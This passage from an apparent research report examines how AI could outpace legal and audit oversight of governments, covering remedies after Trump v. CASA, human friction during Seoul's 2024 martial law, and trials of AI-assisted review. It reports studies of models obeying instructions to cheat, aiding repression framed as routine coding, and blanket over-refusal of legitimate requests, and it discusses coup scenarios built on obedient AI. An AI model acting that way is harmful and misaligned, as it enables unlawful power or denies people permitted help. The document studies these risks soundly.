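Sampling has limits, though. If only one action in 1,000 is unlawful, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. If checking is hard and the auditor misses half of the violations reviewed, the chance of catching at least one with 60 checks falls to about 78 percent, and it takes about 120 checks to get back to 95 percent. The auditor also needs a complete list of actions to sample from, which an agency may be slow to supply. And when 5 percent of decisions are unlawful, a sample of 60 turns up three unlawful ones on average. If the agency made 10,000 decisions, about 497 more unlawful ones remain undetected, and their victims may not know they were wronged.

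Machine checking also becomes much cheaper when it is selective. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested this on AI agents that write software. When the same model checked every step, the job cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as with no checking. With a small separate model as the checker, it still cost 2.1 to 2.3 times as much. Occasional checks can recover their cost if they shorten the job by catching mistakes early. When the same model checked 15 percent of the steps, it had to shorten the job by 22 percent to break even. The largest reductions observed for the two models tested were 17 and 19 percent, just short of this. With the separate checker, a 10 percent reduction would be enough. These computing costs are small beside a lawyer's salary, and a bug in a program is easier to recognise than an unlawful refusal. Still, the result suggests that a government could not assume that having AI check its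 own work at every step would be free.

Overseers can also deter violations they would never have found. Suppose a company gains $1,000 from each unlawful charge to a customer. A regulator examines 2 percent of charges and fines the company $60,000 for each violation it finds. The expected fine is $1,200, so the charge isn't worth making. If AI lets the company make five times as many charges and the regulator examines the same number as before, the chance of detection drops to 0.4 percent and the expected fine to $240. The regulator would have to raise the fine above $250,000 to deter the company again.

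But this considers each charge in isolation. A company that makes 500 unlawful charges, each with a 0.4 percent chance of detection, has about an 87 percent chance that the regulator finds at least one. If that discovery leads the regulator to examine the rest, large-scale lawbreaking is risky even when checks are rare. Deterrence works less well on governments, because an agency pays its fines with public money. Officials are more likely to worry about exposure and their careers than about fines.

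### Batch remedies after *Trump v. CASA*

Finding an unlawful pattern achieves little if every victim must then sue separately. A batch remedy avoids this by reversing many decisions at once, as when one American court order restored many cancelled humanities grants. An agency's ability to make 12,000 decisions in a day matters little if a court can undo them all in one case.

In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices restricted the broadest remedy of this kind, the *universal injunction*, which forbids the government to apply a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. Three district courts had issued universal injunctions against President Trump's attempt to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States. The majority held that federal courts probably lack this power under the Judiciary Act of 1789, because English and early American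 courts gave such relief only to the parties in the case.

Courts may still give plaintiffs "complete relief", even if other people happen to benefit. The opinion uses the example of a neighbour who plays loud music all night. An order to turn it down helps the whole street, but only the person who sued can enforce it. If the noise continues, anyone else on the street has to bring their own case. When the defendant is the federal government, a new plaintiff also can't use an earlier plaintiff's victory to stop it from arguing the same point again.

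The government had complained that universal injunctions made checking too easy. A challenger needed to win only once, while the government had to win in every court where somebody sued. This verification asymmetry favoured the overseer, and *CASA* removed part of it. The loss matters most for actions that AI makes easier to take. *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) points out that the ruling preserves broad orders where the remedy is indivisible, as with a border wall that the government either funds or doesn't. The remedy for stopping 12,000 benefit payments is divisible, because a court can give one household complete relief by restoring only that household's payment.

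Sohoni lists other ways that remain to win relief for many people at once: class actions, suits by states or associations, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. The justices expressly left open whether that phrase lets a court cancel a policy for everyone. Sohoni argues that the Trump administration has exaggerated the ruling and wrongly accused judges who still grant broad relief of defying it.

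The record so far mostly supports her reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) tracked the 34 nationwide injunctions that courts issued in the five months of Trump's second term before the decision. Fourteen were still in force a year later. Higher courts or the parties had ended five, but only one of those decisions relied even partly on *CASA*. In the citizenship litigation, an appeals court upheld one universal injunction because the states needed it for complete relief, and another court replaced its order with one that protected a class.

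Courts issued 16 new nationwide injunctions in the following year, or about 1.3 a month, down from about 6.5 a month in the earlier five months. The president also signed fewer executive orders, 104 in that year compared with 164 in the earlier five months. The number of nationwide injunctions per 100 executive orders therefore fell less sharply, from about 21 to 15. This measure is crude, since many of the cases concerned other kinds of policy, but it suggests that *CASA* explains only part of the decline. Some plaintiffs have probably switched to class actions as well.

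The Congressional Research Service also describes how narrow remedies could lengthen oversight lag. A government that loses a case that blocks a policy nationwide has to appeal to keep the policy. If it loses only to individual plaintiffs, it can stop applying the policy to them, never appeal, and keep applying it to everyone else. This works better the more clearly unlawful the policy is, because the government loses every case and there is no losing plaintiff to appeal to the Supreme Court. The government did appeal its losses over citizenship, so the danger remains hypothetical there.

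Immigration detention shows what happens when no court order resolves many cases at once. The Trump administration began denying bond hearings to immigrants it wanted to deport, including people who had been living in the United States. Most appeals courts that considered the policy found it unlawful, but two upheld it (Kunzelman, 2026, *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants*). A federal court in California certified a class and ordered hearings. In March 2026 an appeals court suspended that order for most people outside one California district (Nepyork, *31,357 Immigrants File Habeas Petitions to Challenge ICE Detention Over Six Months*).

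Detainees elsewhere had to file habeas corpus petitions, which ask a judge to rule on one person's detention. TRAC, which compiles federal court records, counted 31,357 of them between October 2025 and March 2026, or about 170 a day. Newsday reported that Judge Clay Land in Georgia had already issued what he called "clear and definitive rulings" against the policy, but still had to order a hearing for each detainee. He called the result "an administrative judicial emergency". By June the petitions were delaying civil cases and forcing courts to hire staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Detention Cases Weigh on Courts, Months After Spike* (2026).

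This surge in cases is close to a real-life version of the backlog model, though neither AI nor *CASA* caused it. The same main legal question comes up in thousands of files. On 1 October 2026, a year after TRAC's count began, the Supreme Court agreed to settle that question.

### When both sides invest more

Actors and overseers will both get better tools, but research on warfare suggests that the gains won't cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens to an attacker's prospects when both sides increase their efforts equally. In several cases, the increases help the attacker at first and the defender later.

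Their clearest example is the search for software flaws. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and fixes *D*. As long as neither number exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to end up with *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* usable flaws. With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws left to the attacker |
| --- | --- |
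| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they tend to find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. With enough searching, the defender finds nearly all the flaws. In tax law, for example, AI might first help companies find loopholes that the tax authority had missed, and better AI might then help the authority close almost all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the defender benefits if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

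In the model, no new flaws appear, but an agency that issues 500 orders a month keeps creating them. The paper's missile example fits that situation better. Each defensive missile has some chance of stopping an incoming one, and the defender can't build a solid wall of missiles because they would get in each other's way. If both sides fire five times as many, the same share gets through, so five times as many hit the target. Similarly, suppose an agency takes 100 unlawful actions and its overseer stops 80 of them. If both become five times as productive, the overseer stops 400 of 500 and misses 100 instead of 20, so 80 more people suffer an unlawful decision even though the overseer has kept pace.

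One weakness of the comparison with war is that most agencies are not trying to get unlawful decisions past a judge. But two of the conditions that Garfinkel and Dafoe identify apply well to oversight. Defence wins in the long run if the defender can cover every point and if defending a point really stops an attack there. An overseer can cover every point when each check takes little work, for instance when software recalculates every benefit payment. The second condition holds for an irreversible action only if the check comes first.

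### When checking falls behind

AI puts the most strain on checking when an agency makes many decisions that each depend on different facts, as in asylum cases. A sample can show that 5 percent of refusals are wrong without showing which ones. A court could order new decisions on every refusal, but the same agency would make them, and each applicant may still need a hearing that AI can't shorten much. If the agency also holds the evidence and can generate persuasive reasons for every refusal, even the sample becomes unreliable.

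The hypothetical benefits agency is a much easier case, because one faulty income figure caused all 12,000 stopped payments. A reviewer would find the error by checking a handful of files, and one ruling could correct it if the law allowed relief for the whole group.

Random audits and batch remedies don't help with rare, irreversible actions, such as the cyber operation in Rozenshtein's 3:47 a.m. scenario. These actions need to be checked beforehand, and the actor has to wait for the check.

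## Experiments: do machines remove the friction that people provide?

Somebody has to carry out an order before it takes effect, and this is a check on power even if no court or legislature is involved. An official who objects can refuse, ask for the order in writing, delay it or tell a reporter. *Bureaucratic friction* is the delay, cost and chance of refusal that arise because an order must pass through many people. It exists mostly because rulers had no way to act without other people, not because anyone designed it to limit power. Legislatures have since strengthened it, for instance by protecting American federal employees who refuse to break the law.

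### Reluctant and expensive people

Officials hesitate partly because they fear the personal consequences. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that an American official who deliberately violates someone's rights can go to prison, and that the victim can sometimes sue. Lawsuits are the weaker threat, because immunity rules protect many officials and governments often pay the damages for the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues regard a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" as a significant safeguard against tyranny, since an aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom may refuse.

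Employing people is also expensive, which limits a government even when they all obey. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker police had put on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers, privacy had depended mostly on practical obstacles. Following a car for four weeks took a large team, so police did it only in important cases.

Suppose following one person takes three officers at a time, and covering every hour of the week takes five such teams. Following 10,000 people would then take 150,000 officers. If software tracked them instead and each analyst on duty supervised the tracking of 100 people, the job would take 500 analysts. No legislature set the limit that staffing placed on surveillance, so there may be no law to replace it when the cost falls. Lawfare's research agenda includes the open question of which reforms would protect civil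 liberties if automated intelligence work cost almost nothing.

### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korea has an unusually detailed record of people creating friction during a declaration of martial law. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it at 22:27 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could vote to demand that he lift it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes what individual officers did next. The special forces' helicopters needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because nobody would clearly explain the flight's purpose. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, but he told his troops not to cross the bridge that led there. At the counterintelligence command, all seven legal officers objected to seizing the election commission's servers.

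The helicopters arrived at 23:40, about 40 minutes late, and the Assembly voted at 01:02. Without the colonel's refusals, the troops would have had about two hours before the vote instead of 80 minutes. The refusals delayed the troops until the legislature could respond, which reduces the danger from oversight lag as well as a faster legislature would.

Heroism doesn't explain all of this resistance. Colonel Kim was applying an ordinary rule about airspace, and The Diplomat (2025) reports that field commanders had received only vague directives. A lawmaker said the troops were "soft-pedaling" their orders, and Semafor's *South Korea’s military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) suggests that they may have remembered the prosecutions after earlier coups.

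Many others complied. Some army corps sent troops, and police stopped everyone, including lawmakers, from entering the Assembly. Seoul Shinmun's *‘내란 가담’ 군 전직 간부에 중형* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Seoul court gave several former officers five to 12 years in prison for their part in the blockade and in teams formed to arrest politicians, and acquitted others. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that in September the court sentenced five senior commanders to nine to 18 years.

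Three days after the declaration, one of the five, the special forces chief Kwak Jong-keun, said that he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out because it was "clearly illegal", according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024), and he became known for this refusal. But he had already sent his troops to parliament, and the court found that he had played the leading role in deploying them and trying to stop the vote. 최 (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, a Korean report on the verdict, also says the court found that another commander's troops did not use direct force because officers and soldiers on the scene had carried out their orders passively and citizens had resisted. So the friction that night came mainly from the lower ranks, after most of those at the top had gone along.

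### A workforce loyal to one leader

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could remove this protection entirely. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that even dictators depend on others to fight, govern and produce, and that sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace those people with systems loyal to one person. The leader would not need to automate a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. After the coup, the leader could replace human allies too.

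They don't expect such loyalty by default, because military and government systems would attract scrutiny and pressure to make them follow the law. But a head of state has a legitimate claim to obedience and may want more of it for ordinary reasons, long before planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then obey some illegal orders. At the time of writing, military AI followed instructions, and human operators judged whether those instructions were legal. Letting it refuse orders would mean trusting it with a judgment that armies had kept for people.

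The full argument assumes AI that outperforms top experts at strategy and weapons design, as well as robots that can replace soldiers. A weaker version requires only that an agency replace its most reluctant clerks with AI, though governments may be slow to do even that. Both versions depend on machines being more obedient than the people they replace, which researchers can test.

### Die rolls and tax returns

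The most direct comparison is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 13 experiments published in *Nature*. In the main task, a standard measure of cheating, a participant sees a die roll, reports a number and earns that many cents, so reporting a six every time earns 60 cents over ten rolls.

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to do the reporting. Another 975 people acted as human agents, who earned more if they followed the instructions. The researchers also gave the instructions to GPT-4, and later to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. A fourth study used a tax return instead of a die. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 percent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. In this study, 869 people acted as human agents.

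Human agents and models both nearly always followed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied about 25 to 40 percent of the time across the two tasks. The models complied about 95 percent of the time on the die task and about 60 percent on the tax return task.

Those differences grow when an order needs agreement from several people or machines. If three people must all agree, and each independently complies 40 percent of the time, the order gets through about 6 percent of the time. With three machines that each comply 95 percent of the time, it gets through about 86 percent of the time. Three copies of the same model would probably make the same choice, so the figure would be closer to 95 percent. People aren't fully independent either, since one refusal can encourage the next.

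Köbis and colleagues then tried to restore some reluctance to cheat with three warnings, ranging from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting. They placed each one either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. In the die task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations of warning and placement. Cheating remained the three newer models' most common behavior unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's request. A safeguard placed there is hard to use against an official, because the official is the user who writes the request.

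Two earlier studies, with 597 and 801 participants, examined the people giving the orders. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to write the machine's rule for every possible roll, about 75 percent asked for honest reports. Only about 15 percent did so when they could turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" and leave the method to the machine. In Seoul, a vague order caused a delay because a colonel wanted to know what it meant. A machine that fills in the details removes that delay and lets the person in charge avoid saying anything incriminating.

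These rates don't carry over to real officials. Participants risked a few cents, and nobody could demote or prosecute them. Real officials may lose their careers for refusing or go to prison for complying, so their compliance could be higher or lower. The human agents also couldn't leak the order or stall until somebody intervened, though much of the friction people provide comes from such acts. The result is better evidence about the models of 2023 and 2024, which did not reproduce ordinary human reluctance unless somebody added it.

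*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), a newer comparison, suggests that the gap had not fully closed. People and AI agents infringed copyright at similar rates when nobody mentioned the law. When the researchers told both to respect intellectual property, the agents were much more likely than the people to choose copyrighted material.

### Will newer models refuse?

Some models now refuse openly authoritarian requests. In March 2026 the political scientist Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, tested five models on 138 scenarios, including a request to build a system that disrupts protests and uses facial recognition to identify the organisers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. But all five nearly always helped when the request was a routine programming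 job whose purpose was clear only from the surrounding software. AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against human ratings.

The programming result matters more for government than the results from direct requests, because a ministry will ask an employee to fix a database but seldom to build a whole system of repression. Human clerks also miss the purpose of such work, though they can ask colleagues.

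*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on requests to gain power at someone else's expense. The refusal rate averaged 23.6 percent, and rose from 13.8 percent when an individual would lose power to 41.3 percent when a whole society would. The models also refused 20.3 percent of comparison requests in which nobody's power changed, so some of the refusals in the main test reflected general caution. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The requests also specified no unlawful methods, so the models could well refuse plainly illegal ones more often.

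How much a machine resists depends heavily on which one the government buys. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants bound by an environmental regulation. Compliant suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Under identical conditions, compliance rates differed by 46 percentage points between the most and least compliant models. Some models followed the regulation however it was worded, while others were more likely to break it when the stated penalty was low. A leader who wanted an obedient assistant could therefore choose one. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people choosing an agent by its record preferred dishonest ones, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans.

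Armies may not want models to refuse at all. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for military use, counts refusal as a failure, because a commander may need an answer about when force is lawful. The models it tested had refusal rates below 2 percent. *WARBENCH* (2026), which uses 136 military scenarios, comes closer to testing an official's legal judgment. Every model it tested sometimes failed to follow the law of armed conflict. Commercial models also refused all the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, apparently because the topic was sensitive. Refusing every order about one region would be a weak check on officials, because it does not separate lawful orders from unlawful ones.

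### The case against friction

Friction can stop lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences rather than give them to same-sex couples, whose right to marry the Supreme Court had just upheld. The couples had to wait, and a federal judge jailed her for five days. Like the officers in Seoul, she followed her conscience against an order from above.

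More often, the friction people provide involves no principle. A claimant waits months for a benefit because five people must approve it, and a slow licensing office protects the companies that already have licences. A newly elected government depends on staff who served its predecessor and may prefer the old policy. If those staff stall a lawful programme until the next election, they have overruled the voters, which probably shouldn't count as a check on power.

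Officials can also use friction against overseers. An employee who might leak a document to Congress can also deliberately lose one that an auditor has requested. Lawfare's agenda includes the question of whether developers could design government AI to comply automatically with court orders and congressional subpoenas. Such a system would be more obedient than a human official and easier to oversee. That makes it hard to defend all friction, though the refusal of unlawful orders seems worth keeping.

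### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues want to build that refusal into the machine. Their *law-following AI* would be loyal to the person it works for, but it would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble. The idea follows ordinary employment practice. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law already expects human agents to obey it whatever their employer wants. Governments bar people with certain convictions from sensitive jobs, and O'Keefe's group would likewise bar AI systems that cannot show they reliably follow the law.

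One of their examples shows why a later check is not enough. A prisoner needs daily medicine to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. The warden, annoyed by a disrespectful remark, forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner's lawyer cannot call back until the next day, so a temporary court order would come too late. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but American law does not treat an AI warden as a person he can sue, and in a state with strong immunity he may get nothing from the government either. An AI system that refused to forge the note would have prevented the injury.

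The first difficulty is technical, since developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will follow any set of rules. Measuring whether a model reasons well about law is also hard. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that law differs between countries and that judges' opinions often leave out part of their reasoning. A model might also learn to refuse some groups of people more often than others, which could itself be illegal.

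Then somebody has to decide how the system should read the law. Judges disagree about whether to follow a statute's literal words or its purpose, and a developer would have to pick an approach for millions of decisions. In a constitutional crisis, the president's lawyers and the courts may say opposite things. The legal officers in Seoul had only hours to judge an order that came with the president's authority. Strict obedience to the law also has the drawback that Rozenshtein sees in perfect enforcement, and participants at the workshop doubted that an AI system should follow every law to the letter.

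A machine that refuses unlawful requests can also protect bad law. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time. In most cases they recognised the problem with the rule but still declined to help. Under an authoritarian government this could strengthen the ruler, a danger that *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) also raises. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) found that all but one of the Chinese-developed models they tested were 55 to 78 percentage points less willing to help with factually grounded criticism of China than with comparable harmless claims.

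In a democracy, the opposite worry is that a private company will decide what an elected government may do. Hall takes this worry seriously because a request to "streamline content moderation" may be ordinary administration or censorship, depending on information the model doesn't have. Legislators could partly address this worry by writing the limits themselves.

Lawmakers would probably have to require suppliers to build refusal into government AI systems, because the executive has little reason to restrain itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that officials have every incentive to find out whether a model secretly favours its developer, but none to find out whether it favours them. Officials can also punish a supplier that insists on limits. The Brennan Center recounts that the US Defense Department designated Anthropic, the developer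 of Claude, a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal court in California found one such designation unconstitutional, but in September an appeals court upheld another. Unless Congress requires every supplier to build in refusal, a company that does so may therefore lose government business to one that doesn't.

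## Experiments: does AI make legal and audit review faster and more accurate?

Overseers spend much of their time reading and writing, which language models do well. The second premise of the oversight-lag argument is that overseers gain less speed from AI than the actors they check, and it could be false if AI speeds up this work enough. Researchers can test part of this by giving an AI tool to some reviewers and not others, then timing both groups and grading their work.

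Most of these trials used law students, who are easier to recruit than judges. Most also tested models that developers have since replaced with much better ones, so the tools' measured error rates are out of date. The findings about how people check a machine's work are probably less outdated.

### Legal research and writing

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, which is now dated. Law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Those who used it worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

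Schwarcz and another group of colleagues then tested two newer tools, both from 2024, with 127 students. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview (an early model that plans its answer first) and two with Vincent (a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers) (Michigan Law, 2025). The tasks included drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Both tools substantially improved quality in four of the six tasks, according to LawSites (2025). AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38 to 140 percent across five of the tasks. It also reports that students using Vincent had about the same rate of *hallucinations*, or invented material, as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones.

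University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial there with about 100 students. It reports that students who used AI to pull together legal sources did 50 to 70 percent better than the others and finished sooner. Everyone then wrote an analysis without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. In the last stage, everyone revised their memo with AI. Weak drafts often improved but strong ones sometimes got worse, so revising with AI may be riskier for skilled reviewers, such as experienced judges, than for novices.

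The kind of help AI gives readers seems to matter a great deal. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested AI highlighting and AI summaries of legal complaints with 206 law students. Highlighting cut the time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, but summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. One likely reason is that a highlight takes readers to the original words, while a careful reader of a summary has to go back and find the passage it is based on.

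### Checking court files

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to an overseer's routine work. A *default judgment* is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. In Los Angeles, only 6 percent of people sued over debts respond, so court staff are often the only people who check the claim. They review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, spending about four minutes on each.

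The court's existing review missed many defects. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 percent should have failed outright, 10 percent claimed too much money and 32 percent needed corrections before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds studied, although six had defects serious enough to bar judgment.

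The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, that checks each legal requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant spent 25.9 percent less time per requirement on average, and their accuracy was 6.0 percent higher, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The table leaves out two requirements that every case met.

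| Requirement | Students alone: correct | Assistant alone: correct | Students with assistant: correct | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last payment proved, and claim brought in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance proved | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Ownership of the debt proved | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

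The clearest gains came where a student would otherwise have to search many pages for one fact. AI helps the overseer in such searches because confirming that a date appears on page 31 takes less time than finding it.

The result is less impressive for a busy court. AI cut the students' time per case from about 5.8 minutes to 4.3, but that is still slightly slower than the court's staff are without it, so the tool might give the court better decisions but not faster ones. The trial also contained few serious defects. Among the 11 reviews of cases that should have failed outright, students alone rejected eight and students with the assistant rejected nine. The evidence is stronger for inflated claims, where the number caught rose from 11 of 18 to 17 of 18.

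### Sitting judges in Pakistan

The best evidence from working judges comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received access to JudgeGPT and six lectures on how to use it. JudgeGPT is a chatbot that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models with a library of Pakistani judgments and statutes. The second group, of 180, received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course.

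Access alone did little to increase judges' use of AI. Judges given the tailored lectures sent about 212 more prompts than judges without access, while those given only the general course sent about 25 more. A court that buys a licence but skips the training might therefore see hardly any effect.

Official records list resolved cases by district, so the researchers compared districts with more trained judges to those with fewer. In districts where about 20 percent of judges had the tool and the lectures, courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases than average, or about 1,848 more a year per district. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases hardly changed, and if anything fell. It will take years to learn whether higher courts reverse more of these judgments.

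An effect this large is a little hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3 percent on their own, each of them resolved almost a third more cases. Before the trial, judges reported spending about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments. To resolve that many more cases in a 45-hour week, they would have to cut the research and writing time per case by about two-thirds, unless AI also shortened their other work. Perhaps colleagues without access benefited too, or the district figures reflect something else that changed in 2024. Still, even half of the estimated gain would help a court system with fewer than two judges per 100,000 people.

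Legislative staff and public audit offices still seem to lack a comparable trial.

### Wrong law

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, an August 2026 study of Indian law, found that leading models were reliable on established contract principles and older cases but struggled with recent changes to statutes. The rate of confident errors reached 31.7 percent on changes such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act, which governs remedies like the enforcement of contracts.

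This weakness matters to overseers because the actions they check often rest on new rules. A tool that retrieves the current statute should make fewer such errors, as Vincent's low rate of hallucinations suggests, but someone has to keep its library up to date. In an accompanying survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often, so people who have never seen one may check too little.

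### Deciding an appeal

Some researchers have asked models to decide cases themselves. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent but not on sympathy for the defendant, which had somewhat influenced the human judges.

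Later experiments by Posner and his collaborators produced a similar pattern. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture he gave in April 2026, describes how they compared models with human judges on deciding which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without error, while the judges disagreed and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner doesn't conclude that models should replace judges. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want them on the bench. A strict rule-follower would be better at checking whether an agency gave 30 days' notice than whether a fine was proportionate.

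Consistency also depends on the question. Carissa Chen put 100 historical questions about the meaning of words in law to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. Harvard Law School reports that their answers varied over time, so the same model might answer differently a few months later. Two people with identical claims could then get different results because their cases came up in different months.

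Posner and Saran varied the defendant and the precedent, but not how well each side argued its case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much that matters. It used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge. Because sides were assigned at random, each advocate would have won about half the time if the judge had ignored how well the cases were argued. The stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the judge.

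The gap widened when the strongest advocate faced the weakest. The strongest won about 66 to 79 percent of the time when large commercial models from late 2025 were the judges, and about 90 percent of the time when one DeepSeek model was the judge. Suttle and Lillis also gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. This changed the stronger advocate's average advantage by no more than 1.5 percentage points in the six large commercial set-ups, so the advantage can't have come only from thinking of points that the other side missed.

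If a tribunal relied on a model in close cases, an agency with an excellent drafting system would have an advantage over a claimant using a free chatbot, regardless of the merits of the case. Better lawyers also help their clients in front of human judges.

### Auditors

Experiments with auditors have mostly studied judgment, and few have measured how much time AI saves. They also mostly concern accounting firms that audit companies, so they are only indirect evidence about the offices that audit governments.

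In one pair of experiments, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. They then worked through a case with advice from specialists, some of it based heavily on AI (Gies College of Business, 2026). The researchers explain in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that auditors who felt their skills were under threat tended to discount good AI-based advice, and then accepted more of the aggressive estimates that the client's managers had made.

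Auditors may also fail to act on what a tool finds. *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which a data test flagged possible fraud. Auditors who had inherited the test were less likely to follow up than those who had helped develop it. A short memo explaining how colleagues had built the test reduced the difference, which makes such a memo a simple remedy for audit offices that buy ready-made software.

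Other results depend on the people around the auditor. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment where auditors' belief that a tool was sophisticated could bias their judgment. The effect disappeared when a supervisor had expressed concern that the auditors were missing signs of a misstatement. In *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me*, auditors were more willing to raise a problem when they used a generative AI chatbot, especially if they were working remotely.

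None of this shows whether generative AI makes audits more accurate overall. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments that would address part of the question. They predict that automating the work will make auditors less motivated and their later judgments worse.

### Trusting the machine too much

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias could cancel much of the benefit of giving overseers AI, because reviewers who approve whatever the tool suggests work quickly without checking anything.

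*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 online workers on a task close to regulatory work, checking emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Workers caught 82 percent of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, but people who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors.

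The missed errors can't all be attributed to automation bias. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done alone. For one table, the suggestion was correct but hard to confirm, and only 21 percent of workers accepted it. Most people got that table wrong by distrusting the AI, which suggests that they found the rules difficult whether the AI was right or wrong.

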